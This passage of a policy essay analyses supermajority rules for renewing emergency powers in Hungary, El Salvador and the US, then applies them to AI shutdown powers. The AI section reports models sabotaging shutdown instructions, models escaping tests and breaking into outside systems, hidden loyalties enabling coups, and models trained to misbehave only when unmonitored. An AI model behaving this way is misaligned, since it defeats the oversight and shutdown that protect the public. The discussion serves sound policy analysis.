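On 16 June 2020 the Assembly voted 191 to 0 to end the state of danger, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Lawmakers vote to end gov't emergency powers*. The emergency had lasted just over three months, so the opposition's fear of indefinite rule by decree had proved wrong, at least for the time being.

The Assembly passed a second law, which kept some emergency measures in force and created a new kind of health emergency. According to D&T's *State of Danger Replaced by Disease Control Preparedness* (2020), the government could declare a health crisis whenever it considered it necessary and again rule by decree. The provisions that needed a two-thirds majority passed by 135 votes to 54, with three abstentions.

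The powers in a health crisis were narrower than those under Act XII, but the government could use them without first asking the Assembly. The government had obtained a substitute law, as described in the earlier discussion of evasion. A rising threshold for renewing a state of danger would not have prevented this.

### From the epidemic to the war in Ukraine

The government declared another state of danger in November 2020, during the second wave of the epidemic. The Hungarian National Assembly's *Act CIX of 2020* (2020) again authorised emergency decrees and again suspended by-elections. Emergency rule over COVID-19 continued until 1 June 2022, according to 444's *Nyugi van* (2026).

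By then another emergency was in force. On 24 May 2022, the day his fifth government took office, Orbán announced a state of danger over the war in Ukraine. The constitution had allowed a state of danger only for a natural disaster or industrial accident until the Assembly amended it that same day to add armed conflicts, wars and humanitarian disasters in neighbouring countries.

This was a new declaration on a new ground, so a ban on declaring an emergency twice on the same facts would not have stopped it. Under Ackerman's step-down rule, it would have faced a higher threshold because it followed another emergency. But the governing parties had changed the constitution to permit the declaration, and they could have changed a step-down rule in the same vote.

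Under the present rules, a state of danger lasts 30 days unless the Assembly authorises the government to extend it. The Assembly authorised extensions several times, most recently in autumn 2025, when it allowed another 180 days, to 13 May 2026, according to 24.hu's *Hat év után véget ért a vészhelyzeti kormányzás* (2026). Over four years, the government issued more than 170 decrees under the wartime emergency.

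An escalating rule could have ended the emergency more than three and a half years earlier. Fidesz and its allies held 135 seats after the 2022 election. With only their votes, renewal would have passed at 60 per cent in August 2022 but fallen five votes short of 70 per cent in early October.

Mi Hazánk, a far-right party outside the government, had six seats and could have supplied the five votes the government lacked. At an 80 per cent threshold, the government would have been 25 votes short and would have needed some of its main opponents. It could also have used its 135 seats to amend the constitution and abolish the rule.

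### An election ends the emergency

In April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán's Fidesz by 141 seats to 52, according to Report's *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026). Magyar had campaigned against Orbán's system of government, but his first request was for the outgoing government to extend the emergency to 31 May.

He wanted time to deal with the decrees, which would all lapse with the emergency. Infostart's *Már csak néhány óráig tart a veszélyhelyzeti kormányzás* (2026) warned that letting them lapse together would have caused legal chaos. Many of the decrees had little to do with the war. They covered mortgages, home insurance, farm loans and fuel prices, and mfor.hu's *Nem lehetett várni* lists a cap on the retail margin for shower gel and nappies.

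Orbán's government did not extend the emergency. At its first sitting, on 9 May, the new Assembly turned the most important decrees into ordinary law, which took effect when the emergency ended. Some measures, such as a suspension of loan repayments for farmers, have expiry dates, but others do not, including a police power to close premises temporarily during some organised crime cases.

Israel's laws depend on its permanent emergency in much the same way. The longer an emergency lasts, the more ordinary policy depends on it, and the more a minority would disrupt by refusing renewal. Opponents of Hungary's wartime emergency would have been voting on just over four months of decrees in early October 2022, but on four years of them by 2026, when refusal would have been much harder to defend. This is a good reason to use a rising threshold early, before the government has made much of its ordinary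 policy by decree.

The legal scholar Mészáros considered it nearly evident in *Carl Schmitt in Hungary* (2020) that Hungary was no longer a constitutional democracy. If he was right, no voting rule would have restrained the government for long. Orbán's quick concession in 2026 suggests that elections, at least, could still remove a dominant party.

### The amendment ceiling

Tisza soon used its own two-thirds majority to amend the constitution, in June 2026 barring anyone who had been prime minister for eight years from holding the post again. The vote was 135 to 50, with six abstentions, according to Haber.ba's *Mađarska usvojila novi Ustav*. In July a second amendment removed the president, Tamás Sulyok, from office. It passed by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to CNA's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*. Euronews' *Hungarian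 president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) reported that Sulyok signed it.

Both amendments got more than the 133 votes they needed but fewer than 140. If Hungary's constitution had required 70 per cent of members to renew an emergency, the members who voted for either amendment could have abolished that requirement, even though they were too few to meet it.

A party determined to keep its emergency powers can either meet the renewal threshold or amend the constitution, so it needs only the smaller of the two majorities. If an amendment requires two-thirds of the members, the renewal stages at 70 and 80 per cent give no more legal protection than a two-thirds rule. The 60 per cent stage is unaffected, because an amendment requires a larger majority.

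This ceiling is partly political, because abolishing a limit on emergency powers by amendment attracts more attention than a routine renewal, and some members may vote for renewal but refuse to abolish the limit. This could be a deterrent in a country that rarely amends its constitution, but it would have been a weak one in Hungary. The July amendment was the seventeenth to a constitution that took effect in 2012, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*.

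A drafter could raise the ceiling by requiring an 80 per cent vote to amend the emergency rule. That requirement would also have to apply to the clause that sets it, or a party with two-thirds of the seats could repeal the clause first and then the emergency rule. Kenya requires a referendum instead, because its emergency rule is part of the Bill of Rights.

Strong entrenchment also makes mistakes harder to correct. Ackerman's step-down rule, for example, has no exception for a genuine second attack. If a constitution required an 80 per cent vote to amend this rule, 40 of Hungary's 199 members of parliament could block a correction that everyone else wanted. Fidesz now has enough members to do this alone.

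Hungarians have recently argued about entrenchment in other areas of law. Fidesz passed several hundred cardinal laws, on subjects including farmland and the central bank, according to *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* (Molnár, 2026). Tisza argued that these laws needlessly restricted any government without a two-thirds majority, and its July amendment reduced the number of subjects that require them. A dominant party can use entrenchment to protect its own policies, so drafters should apply it to the renewal rule and little else.

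Another option is to delay any change to the emergency rule until after the next general election. A government could still remove the rule, but could not benefit from doing so before facing voters. A flawed rule would remain in force for a few years at most, whereas an 80 per cent requirement would let a small minority block reform permanently.

### El Salvador

El Salvador is a harder case because its governing party eventually held more than 80 per cent of the seats. The constitution already limits an emergency to 30 days at a time and sets a fixed threshold: three-quarters of all members must agree before the police can hold people for up to 15 days without bringing them before a judge.

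On 27 March 2022, after gangs killed 62 people in a single day, El Salvador's Legislative Assembly declared an emergency with 67 of its 84 votes. President Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, held 56 seats, and the other votes came from allied parties and a few other members. The Assembly had renewed the emergency more than 40 times by the end of 2025. The police detained more than 80,000 people in that period.

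The next table shows how far the governing parties in Hungary and El Salvador were above or below each threshold, counting only their own seats. The figures for Fidesz include the Christian Democrats.

| Governing party and election | Seats | 60 per cent | Two-thirds | 70 per cent | 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidesz, 2018 | 133 of 199 | +13 | 0 | −7 | −27 |
| Fidesz, 2022 | 135 of 199 | +15 | +2 | −5 | −25 |
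| Tisza, 2026 | 141 of 199 | +21 | +8 | +1 | −19 |
| Nuevas Ideas, 2021 | 56 of 84 | +5 | 0 | −3 | −12 |
| Nuevas Ideas, 2024 | 54 of 60 | +18 | +14 | +12 | +6 |

In 2022, Ackerman's final stage would have required 68 of the 84 votes, one more than the emergency received. If support had stayed at 67, his timetable would have ended the emergency in late September. Bukele would very probably have found the extra vote, but the member who provided it could have asked for something in return, such as quicker court hearings for detainees.

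The election of February 2024 removed even that chance. Nuevas Ideas won about 70 per cent of the vote but 90 per cent of the seats. The previous Assembly had cut the number of seats from 84 to 60 and adopted an allocation method that favours large parties. The party's own 54 members were six more than the 80 per cent threshold required.

El Salvador's experience is a serious problem for Ackerman's claim that an 80 per cent majority cannot last unless terrorists keep striking. Killings there fell steeply after 2022, while the government's share of the Assembly grew. Many voters credited the emergency with reducing the killings and wanted it to continue. Ackerman expected support to shrink as people felt safer, but people who feel safer because of an emergency may be more reluctant to end it.

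Ackerman's test is meant to show that people outside the government's own party accept the need for emergency powers. Supporters of the emergency could say that it passes because a very large majority of elected representatives keep agreeing to it, but their votes do not show such acceptance when one party has 90 per cent of the seats. The people whom the police wrongly detain may have nobody in the Assembly to speak for them.

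El Salvador also shows the limits of delaying constitutional amendments until after an election, since the delay gave no protection once the governing party had won again. The constitution used to require one Assembly to approve an amendment and the next to ratify it. In April 2024 the outgoing Assembly approved a change to this procedure, and in January 2025 the new one ratified it. Three-quarters of a single Assembly, or 45 members, can now amend the constitution. Six months after the ratification, the Assembly abolished the limit on presidential re-election.

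### Votes from more than one party

If a single party can supply a large majority, a constitution could also require support from other parties. The simplest such rule would require members of at least two parties to vote for renewal. It would have been useless in Hungary because Fidesz and the Christian Democrats are legally separate parties that run for election together.

A rule requiring support from at least one opposition party would have been little better. According to Daily News Hungary, the 137 members who supported the accelerated vote on 23 March 2020 included four from Mi Hazánk, an opposition party. A government can satisfy such a rule by finding one small party that agrees with it, or by encouraging a few of its own members to form a new party.

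A better rule would require votes from a share of all the members elected on lists other than the government's. Hungary had 66 such members in 2020. A quota of 20 per cent, like Thailand's for constitutional amendments, would have required 14 of them, and a majority would have required 34. The government had about five of their votes on 23 March, so either quota would have forced it to negotiate with its main opponents. Counting members by the list on which they stood would also stop a government from creating a new opposition party after the election.

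The same rule works badly when the opposition is very small. In El Salvador after 2024, only six members came from outside Nuevas Ideas, and three of those belonged to allied parties. Under a 20 per cent quota, the government would need two of the six votes, which its allies could supply. If the rule required a majority of the six, the government would need four votes and would have to persuade one of the three real opponents.

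If the rule counted the allied parties as part of the government, two of the three remaining members could end an emergency that 57 of their colleagues wanted to continue. The objection about obstructive minorities would then be strongest. Two people are also fairly easy to bribe or threaten.

A cross-party rule is therefore most useful when the government has between about 60 and 80 per cent of the seats, as in Hungary. An opposition facing such a majority represents a substantial part of the public but is too small to stop renewal without special protection. Like a high threshold, the rule needs protection from amendment, since a party with two-thirds of the seats could otherwise abolish it alone.

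Drafters could also give the decision to people outside the governing party's control, such as the independent senators whose votes Trinidad and Tobago's government would have needed. This works only while the governing party cannot replace them. On its first day, in May 2021, El Salvador's Assembly dismissed all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, who would have had to enforce any limit on the emergency.

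Once a party controls both the legislature and the courts, an election may be the only peaceful way to end its emergency powers. Under a dominant party, rules that protect elections and free speech during an emergency therefore matter more than the exact percentage needed for renewal. Act XII left general elections alone, but its prison terms for spreading falsehoods could have discouraged people from criticising how the government used its powers.

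## Whether an ordinary statute can impose the rule

The United States Constitution has no emergency chapter that could contain a rising threshold. Its nearest provision allows the suspension of habeas corpus "in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion" when public safety requires it. At the 1787 convention, Charles Pinckney proposed limiting any suspension to twelve months. The final wording, by Gouverneur Morris, has no time limit, and Ackerman found nothing in James Madison's notes to explain why Morris left it out.

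Ackerman would put his rule in a framework statute, an ordinary law that sets the procedure for using emergency powers. A constitutional amendment would be more secure, but it needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A statute must comply with the Constitution, and Tribe and Gudridge saw a tension here because Ackerman denies that the fight against terrorism is a war, yet the detention power he proposes requires a terrorist attack to count as an invasion.

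Even if the statute were valid, it would be easy to repeal. Suppose a president has the support of 250 representatives and 62 senators when a renewal needs 80 per cent, or 348 and 80. The renewal would fail, but a bill to abolish the thresholds needs only 218 representatives and a majority of senators, or in practice the 60 usually needed to end debate. The president would sign it. These majorities are smaller than the two-thirds of seats that a party in Hungary needed to remove a constitutional limit on its powers.

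Passing the statute is harder than repealing it. A president who disliked the limits could veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override.

### Whether one Congress can bind the next

Under the traditional rule in Anglo-American law, a statute cannot provide that only a large majority may repeal it, because no legislature may bind its successors. If two statutes conflict, the later one prevails. The Supreme Court applied the rule in 1879 to an Ohio law that had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, and discussed it with approval in 1996.

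In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue that courts should abandon the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. Their example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. A later majority could repeal the two-thirds requirement first and then the ban, so the requirement must also apply to its own repeal. Posner and Vermeule think such a law is possible and sometimes useful, for instance to reassure the government's lenders that a later majority will repay them.

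Defenders of the traditional rule say every legislature should have equal authority. Posner and Vermeule reply that legislatures would still be equal if each could bind the ones after it. They also compare entrenchment with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date. Everyone accepts that Congress can enact one, although it also constrains a later Congress, which must act to keep the law.

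The comparison is not wholly convincing, because an ordinary majority can pass an expired law again the same day but cannot override an entrenched one. Posner and Vermeule reply that this objection assumes, without proving, that a later majority is entitled to act by passing a law. They add that Congress can already frustrate later majorities by physical means, such as replacing a park's cement paths with gravel, which keeps cyclists out. But a later majority that wanted cyclists in the park could pay to replace the gravel.

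Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched statute against a later Congress. Judicial enforcement matters for emergency powers because if a bare majority repealed the supermajority thresholds and no court intervened, the president could carry on as if the repeal were valid.

Other countries have treated the question differently. The British Parliament tried to entrench the laws that united England with Scotland and later Great Britain with Ireland, but nineteenth-century Parliaments departed from both. Posner and Vermeule still count these laws as successes because they lasted longer than many constitutions. In a 1969 case, Israel's Supreme Court accepted that the Knesset could entrench Basic Laws against future Knessets. Israel could therefore probably adopt an escalating rule through its own legislature, but it is less certain that the United States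 could do the same.

### Requiring more than a majority

A separate question is whether Congress can require a supermajority to pass a renewal, even if a later Congress can drop the requirement. Posner and Vermeule point out that a constitution could allow entrenched laws and still forbid changes to the voting rules.

This question is awkward for Ackerman. In 1995 he and other scholars published an open letter to Newt Gingrich objecting to an internal House of Representatives rule that required a three-fifths majority to raise tax rates. They argued that the constitution implicitly leaves such decisions to simple majorities. The legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport defended supermajority rules that year, but they accepted the traditional ban on binding later legislatures. In their view, the House could require three-fifths for as long as a majority wanted it to.

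Tribe and Gudridge noted that Ackerman's thresholds raise constitutional questions of this kind. Ackerman also acknowledged that his plan depended on how far Congress may "change the rules of the legislative game". He could argue that the tax rule made it harder to use an everyday power, while his thresholds apply only to a power the constitution treats as exceptional. But the constitution does not require a special majority to suspend habeas corpus either.

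A drafter who wanted renewals to need 60 per cent would have the following options.

| Instrument | Effect | How a simple majority could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date in the law that grants the power | The power ends unless Congress passes another law | Pass another law |
| Internal rule of one chamber | The chamber rejects any renewal with less than 60 per cent | Change or waive the rule |
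| Statute that fixes the majority for both chambers | Both chambers reject any renewal with less than 60 per cent | Repeal the statute, or pass a renewal that overrides it |

Only the expiry date is free of constitutional doubt, but it cannot make the second renewal harder to win than the first.

A drafter might instead make the larger majority a condition of the emergency power. The statute could let the president detain suspects for two months, and for two more if 60 per cent of each chamber agreed. The chambers would then be satisfying a condition in an existing law rather than passing a new one.

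An ordinary statute imposing the rule may conflict with *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, a device that let Congress overrule the executive by votes that never went to the president for signature. A vote that extended the president's powers without his signature might be invalid for the same reason. If the president signed the extension, it would be an ordinary law, for which the constitution requires only a simple majority. Weitzman (2021) argues for a looser reading of *Chadha* that would allow some legislative vetoes and might also permit this design.

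### Vermeule's argument

Vermeule argued in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006) that Ackerman's account of the problem rules out Ackerman's own solution. Posner and Vermeule restate the argument in *Inside or Outside the System?* (2013).

1. After an attack, frightened legislators will vote to give the president sweeping new powers.
2. Presidents want as much power as they can get, and will use the fear to get it.
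3. Congress can repeal a framework statute by a simple majority.
4. The frightened legislators are therefore just as likely to repeal the statute, and the president will urge them to, calling it a dangerous legalism.

Ackerman cannot easily give up the first two premises, because they are his reasons for wanting the statute. If legislators stayed calm and presidents showed restraint, the country would hardly need it. Posner and Vermeule think legal scholars often make this mistake of explaining a problem by the fear or self-interest of officials and then proposing a solution that depends on the same officials acting in the public interest.

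The argument also applies to passing the statute, since a president who wants more power has no obvious reason to sign a law that limits it. Ackerman's answer is that Congress could bargain with the president. In 1971 Congress repealed the law that had let the government detain suspected subversives in an emergency. So when President Bush imprisoned José Padilla, an American citizen, without trial, he had to claim the power to do so as commander in chief under the Constitution. If the Supreme Court rejected that claim, Ackerman reasoned, the president would have to ask Congress for a detention power, and Congress could insist on limits in return.

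This is a good reply because it relies on the president's self-interest, not his public spirit. But it works only if judges would otherwise refuse him the power. Posner and Vermeule note that federal statutes are so numerous and vague that a judge can usually find one that seems to authorise what the president has done. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court drew on several statutes about other matters to let the president suspend legal claims arising from the Iranian hostage crisis.

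Courts sometimes rule against a president's use of emergency powers. Liberal Currents' *Reconstructing the Executive Branch* recounts how the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency economic law. But a president has little reason to bargain with Congress unless he expects to lose in court.

The best reply to the prediction of repeal is that Ackerman's statute would require only a simple majority to give the president emergency powers in the first weeks, when legislators are most frightened. At that point, neither the president nor Congress would have much reason to repeal it. The higher thresholds would apply only months later, and it is consistent to expect, as Ackerman does, that legislators will panic at first and recover by then.

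Posner and Vermeule themselves accept that people can sensibly bind themselves against a weakness they foresee. They imagine judges who, like smokers or dieters, know they would otherwise give in to temptation and so adopt a strict method of interpreting the law. They find this description of judges implausible but consistent. Legislators could adopt Ackerman's statute for a similar reason, so "self-defeating" is too strong a description of his plan, although the statute could still fail in practice.

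The history after September 11 gives reason to doubt that an ordinary statute would hold. Congress authorised the use of military force three days after the attacks (Vermeule 2008, *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*) and passed the PATRIOT Act within weeks, without having to repeal the existing emergency statute. A frightened Congress could likewise leave Ackerman's thresholds in place and pass a separate detention law that has none. Congress could also act once it was calm, as it did when it renewed the PATRIOT Act in 2006, so a majority that likes the powers is as much of a threat to the statute as one that panics.

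Ackerman imagines that Congress had passed his statute in the 1990s. By 2003, he argues, the emergency would have ended for lack of an 80 per cent majority, Padilla would have been free unless prosecutors had charged him, and no court would have let the president hold him without charge. This is plausible if the Congress of late 2001 had left the statute alone, but Vermeule doubts that it would have.

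Vermeule's third premise is also the rule that he and Posner wanted courts to abandon in 2002. The two positions are consistent because the 2002 article is about what the law should be, while the other assumes the law as it stands. But if courts had accepted the 2002 argument, Congress could have required an 80 per cent vote to repeal the thresholds, and a frightened majority of 60 per cent could not lawfully have removed them. Vermeule would then have had to argue that judges would not dare to enforce the requirement.

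### Waiting for a calm period

Ackerman mainly hopes that Congress will pass the statute before the next attack. In a version of his plan in the New Statesman, he warned that such an arrangement was possible "only if we start discussing it now". Passing it early partly answers Posner and Vermeule's doubt, raised in *Accommodating Emergencies*, about whether people can restrain their own fear while they are panicking, because legislators who have already written the rule need only leave it alone later.

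But in calm periods few legislators have a strong reason to work on emergency powers. Ackerman made his proposal in 2004, and in 2006 he hoped that a Democratic victory in the congressional elections would lead to a more sober balance. During Trump's first term, Literary Hub's *The President Has Too Much Power to Make War* suggested that his demagogy might offer the last realistic opportunity for a new framework. Congress did not adopt a rising threshold on any of these occasions. In finance, Menon's *Clarity Before Crisis* (2026) similarly urges Congress to define the triggers and limits of emergency powers before the next crash.

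Congress has passed one framework statute on emergencies, the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A Senate committee under Frank Church and Charles Mathias had found four old emergencies still in force. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they included one from the Korean War and one that Richard Nixon had declared over a postal strike. The Korean War emergency had served as the legal basis for an embargo on Cuba. So Congress can pass a framework statute outside a crisis, though it may need evidence of past abuse first.

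Legislators rejected the strongest proposed limits on emergencies, including a 1975 amendment that would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. Opponents of tighter limits argued that the president needed flexibility.

### What recent bills would change

The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's agreement. After *Chadha*, Congress replaced this procedure with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 majorities in both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared over the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

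The justices discussed the same difficulty when they heard the tariff case in November 2025. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, Justice Amy Coney Barrett said that Congress would need a veto-proof majority to take back the power to impose tariffs. Justice Neil Gorsuch called the process a "one-way ratchet" that moves power to the president.

The best-known reform bill is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which the Republican senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019 and which Weitzman supports. Under the bill, a new emergency would end after 30 days unless both houses approved it by a simple majority, and later renewals would need the same majority. Other prominent bills also appear to rely on simple majorities, and none seems to have adopted a rising threshold.

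The next table shows how many members it would take to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. It assumes that everyone votes and that the vice-president breaks any tie in the Senate in the president's favour.

| Rule | Opponents needed to end the emergency |
|---|---|
| Present law | 290 representatives and 67 senators |
| The 1976 Act before *Chadha* | 218 representatives and 51 senators |
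| Renewal by ordinary majority, as in the ARTICLE ONE Act | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| Ackerman's 80 per cent stage | 88 representatives or 21 senators |

Requiring an ordinary majority for renewal would be a large change, because a majority in either house could end an emergency by refusing to renew it, whereas ending one now takes two-thirds of both. It would also avoid the constitutional doubts about Ackerman's thresholds, since Congress would only be passing laws in the usual way. But a president whose party controlled both houses might win every renewal, much as Israel's governments have. Still, if members had voted as they did in 2019, an ordinary-majority rule would have ended Trump's border emergency.

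## Whether the rule suits emergency powers over AI

Ackerman designed his rule for a government that detains suspects after a terrorist attack. Some legislators in the United States and Britain now want emergency powers over AI, mostly so that the government can shut down a system that has become dangerous. The two American bills that set out such powers in most detail leave renewal to the executive. Requiring a larger legislative majority for each successive renewal would extend Ackerman's argument to a subject he did not consider.

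### Powers to shut down AI

Almost all of these powers are still proposals. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models and ruled out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of such a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of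 damage, in a single incident.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90. The Secretary could renew the final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new written finding on the current facts. Congressional committees would receive a copy of each order within three days, but Congress would not vote on it.

The bill also contains two of the remedies for evasion discussed earlier. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts were materially different. No federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

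The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but only after an incident. Qualifying incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths. Orders under the act would not expire, so nobody would have to renew them. In late November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January.

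California officials and three members of the House published outlines of other emergency shutdown powers in the same month. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes the outlines for not specifying what evidence would justify using the powers.

In Britain, supporters of an AI "kill switch" tried to add one to a cybersecurity bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment that would let the government close data centres if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. A version published by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, would require the minister to report each use of the power to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national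 security* that members of the House of Lords took up the idea in September.

The British government rejected it that month, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). In October the government proposed its own clause, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

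The European Union relies on ordinary regulation. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses, and neither step requires a vote by a legislature.

### Stopping AI and taking it over

These proposals are mainly about stopping or restricting AI. In a crisis, a government might also want to take over AI by seizing a developer's model or data centres, or by forcing the developer to work for the state. Unlike a shutdown, which leaves everybody without the model, a takeover gives the executive a capability that other people lack.

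*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. AI systems that could do the same work would remove this check. The paper also warns about leaders with exclusive access to the most capable systems, and about models secretly trained to serve a particular person.

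Their argument raises a problem for Ackerman's rule, which relies on officials to side with the judges when they order a president who has lost a renewal vote to stop. The more government work the president can give to AI systems under his control, the fewer people can disobey him. A takeover could therefore weaken enforcement of the vote that is supposed to end it.

If 21 senators block the renewal of a takeover, they deprive the president of something he could use against his opponents, but if they block the renewal of a shutdown, they let a company restart a system that the other 79 may think is dangerous.

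The rule's bias towards ordinary law is also harder to defend for AI, because the result of refusing a renewal depends on what ordinary law provides. When emergency detention lapses, the police return to a criminal procedure that lawyers have refined over centuries, whereas an AI developer in the United States returns to a largely voluntary scheme when a shutdown lapses.

A restriction can also concentrate control. An order that stopped every leading developer except one would give that developer a large advantage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could limit a restriction to certain categories of people or certain uses, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. An order therefore seems able to cut off the public while government agencies keep using the model, which would give them nearly exclusive access. The Secretary would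 still have to defend a final order in court.

The bill's exclusivity clause would not necessarily prevent an outright takeover either. It covers only restrictions imposed because a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so it might not apply to a president who took over a model claiming to need it for national defence.

Even safety testing can give the executive some of this advantage. Under Trump's voluntary scheme, the government can have access to a new model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that a bill by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer would make developers give the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, access to their models before release. This is a reasonable way to look for dangerous capabilities, but such a law should forbid the agency to use the models for anything else.

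### Whether the need falls

Ackerman expects the need for detention to fall as the security services work out which suspects matter. The need for a shutdown could also fall after an AI incident, since engineers might find the fault in a few weeks, repair it and show that the repair works. This is the best argument for making a shutdown of a particular model harder to renew.

The need for general restrictions could grow instead. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the length of tasks they can complete half the time was doubling every 89 days.

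Under Ackerman's timetable, the first vote at 80 per cent comes about six months and a week after the emergency begins. By then, the tasks would be nearly three times as long by the Institute's estimate and more than four times as long by METR's. These figures are rough, partly because METR considers its measurements of the longest tasks unreliable.

Models that can do longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, since safeguards may improve too. A model that nobody is allowed to train further should not become more capable. But suppose the government had capped the size of all training runs, the long computations that produce new models. Without the cap, developers would soon build models more capable than the one that caused the emergency. A rising threshold would make the cap harder to renew as the case for it grew stronger.

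An investigation can also reveal that the problem is wider than it first appeared. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, a competitor, then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Anthropic said the models had been left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the company that helped run its tests.

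Several months without reported incidents are weaker evidence of safety for AI than for terrorism, though they would reassure most legislators. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act from the Canary Institute, points out that developers can only train a model against misbehaviour they have detected. The training might stop the misbehaviour, or it might produce a model that misbehaves only when nobody is monitoring it. Either result would reduce the number of reported incidents. Legislators could therefore refuse a renewal when the danger had only become harder to see.

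### Whether the harm grows

A shutdown does more damage the longer it lasts. The developer loses income, and hospitals or banks that depend on the model have to manage without it. But it does not detain anyone. Normalisation is also less of a worry, since it might be healthy for the public to accept safety restrictions on AI as normal.

A takeover is different because much of the harm could happen in the first few days. Anyone with enough computing power can run a developer's model from a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Officials could copy the weights long before the legislature first voted, and no later vote could guarantee that they had deleted every copy.

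Ackerman also assumes that governments will try to keep their emergency powers for too long. This is easy to believe of takeovers but less obvious for shutdowns, since the British government refused the power when legislators offered it, and Trump's order ruled out even compulsory licensing. A developer that is losing money every day will press the government to lift a shutdown, and so will many of its customers. The government may be more likely to lift it too early than too late.

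A president might still shut down a model to punish a company he disliked or to help one of its competitors. A court would be better placed than a blocking minority to prevent this, because the target would be a single company with good lawyers and a strong reason to sue.

### Triggers and evidence

Like Ackerman's rule, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government act only after something had gone wrong, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act on a forecast. Waiting for a serious AI incident would be a poor policy if the first one might also be the worst.

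A forecast based on a test result is easier to check than an intelligence report if outsiders can repeat the test. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, the finding behind a final order would have to include an assessment that uses them. The largest developers would also have to employ a licensed outside auditor. An auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the auditor requirement would cover only about five companies.

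Provisional orders are closer to the unverifiable warnings that Ackerman feared. The Secretary could issue one before anyone had prepared a technical assessment, and the courts could hear only constitutional objections until a final order followed. But the developer could get a hearing within the Commerce Department and see the information the order was based on, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence was adequate.

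Legislators voting on whether to renew an AI shutdown would face a problem that Ackerman did not plan for, because the developer would have most of the secret information about the incident and would want the shutdown to end. After a terrorist attack, the executive has most of the secret information and wants to keep its powers. In its commentary, the Canary Institute criticizes the FRONTIER Act for giving the government no power to demand documents from developers when it investigates an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act includes that power.

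The rising threshold would also make lobbying easier. To defeat a renewal that required a simple majority in the Senate, a developer would need about half the chamber on its side, but it would need only 21 senators if the threshold were 80 per cent. Public opinion might deter senators from siding with the developer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in the November 2026 elections told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. But senators serve six years, and those from safe seats could disappoint some voters and still be re-elected.

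### A shutdown after a break-out

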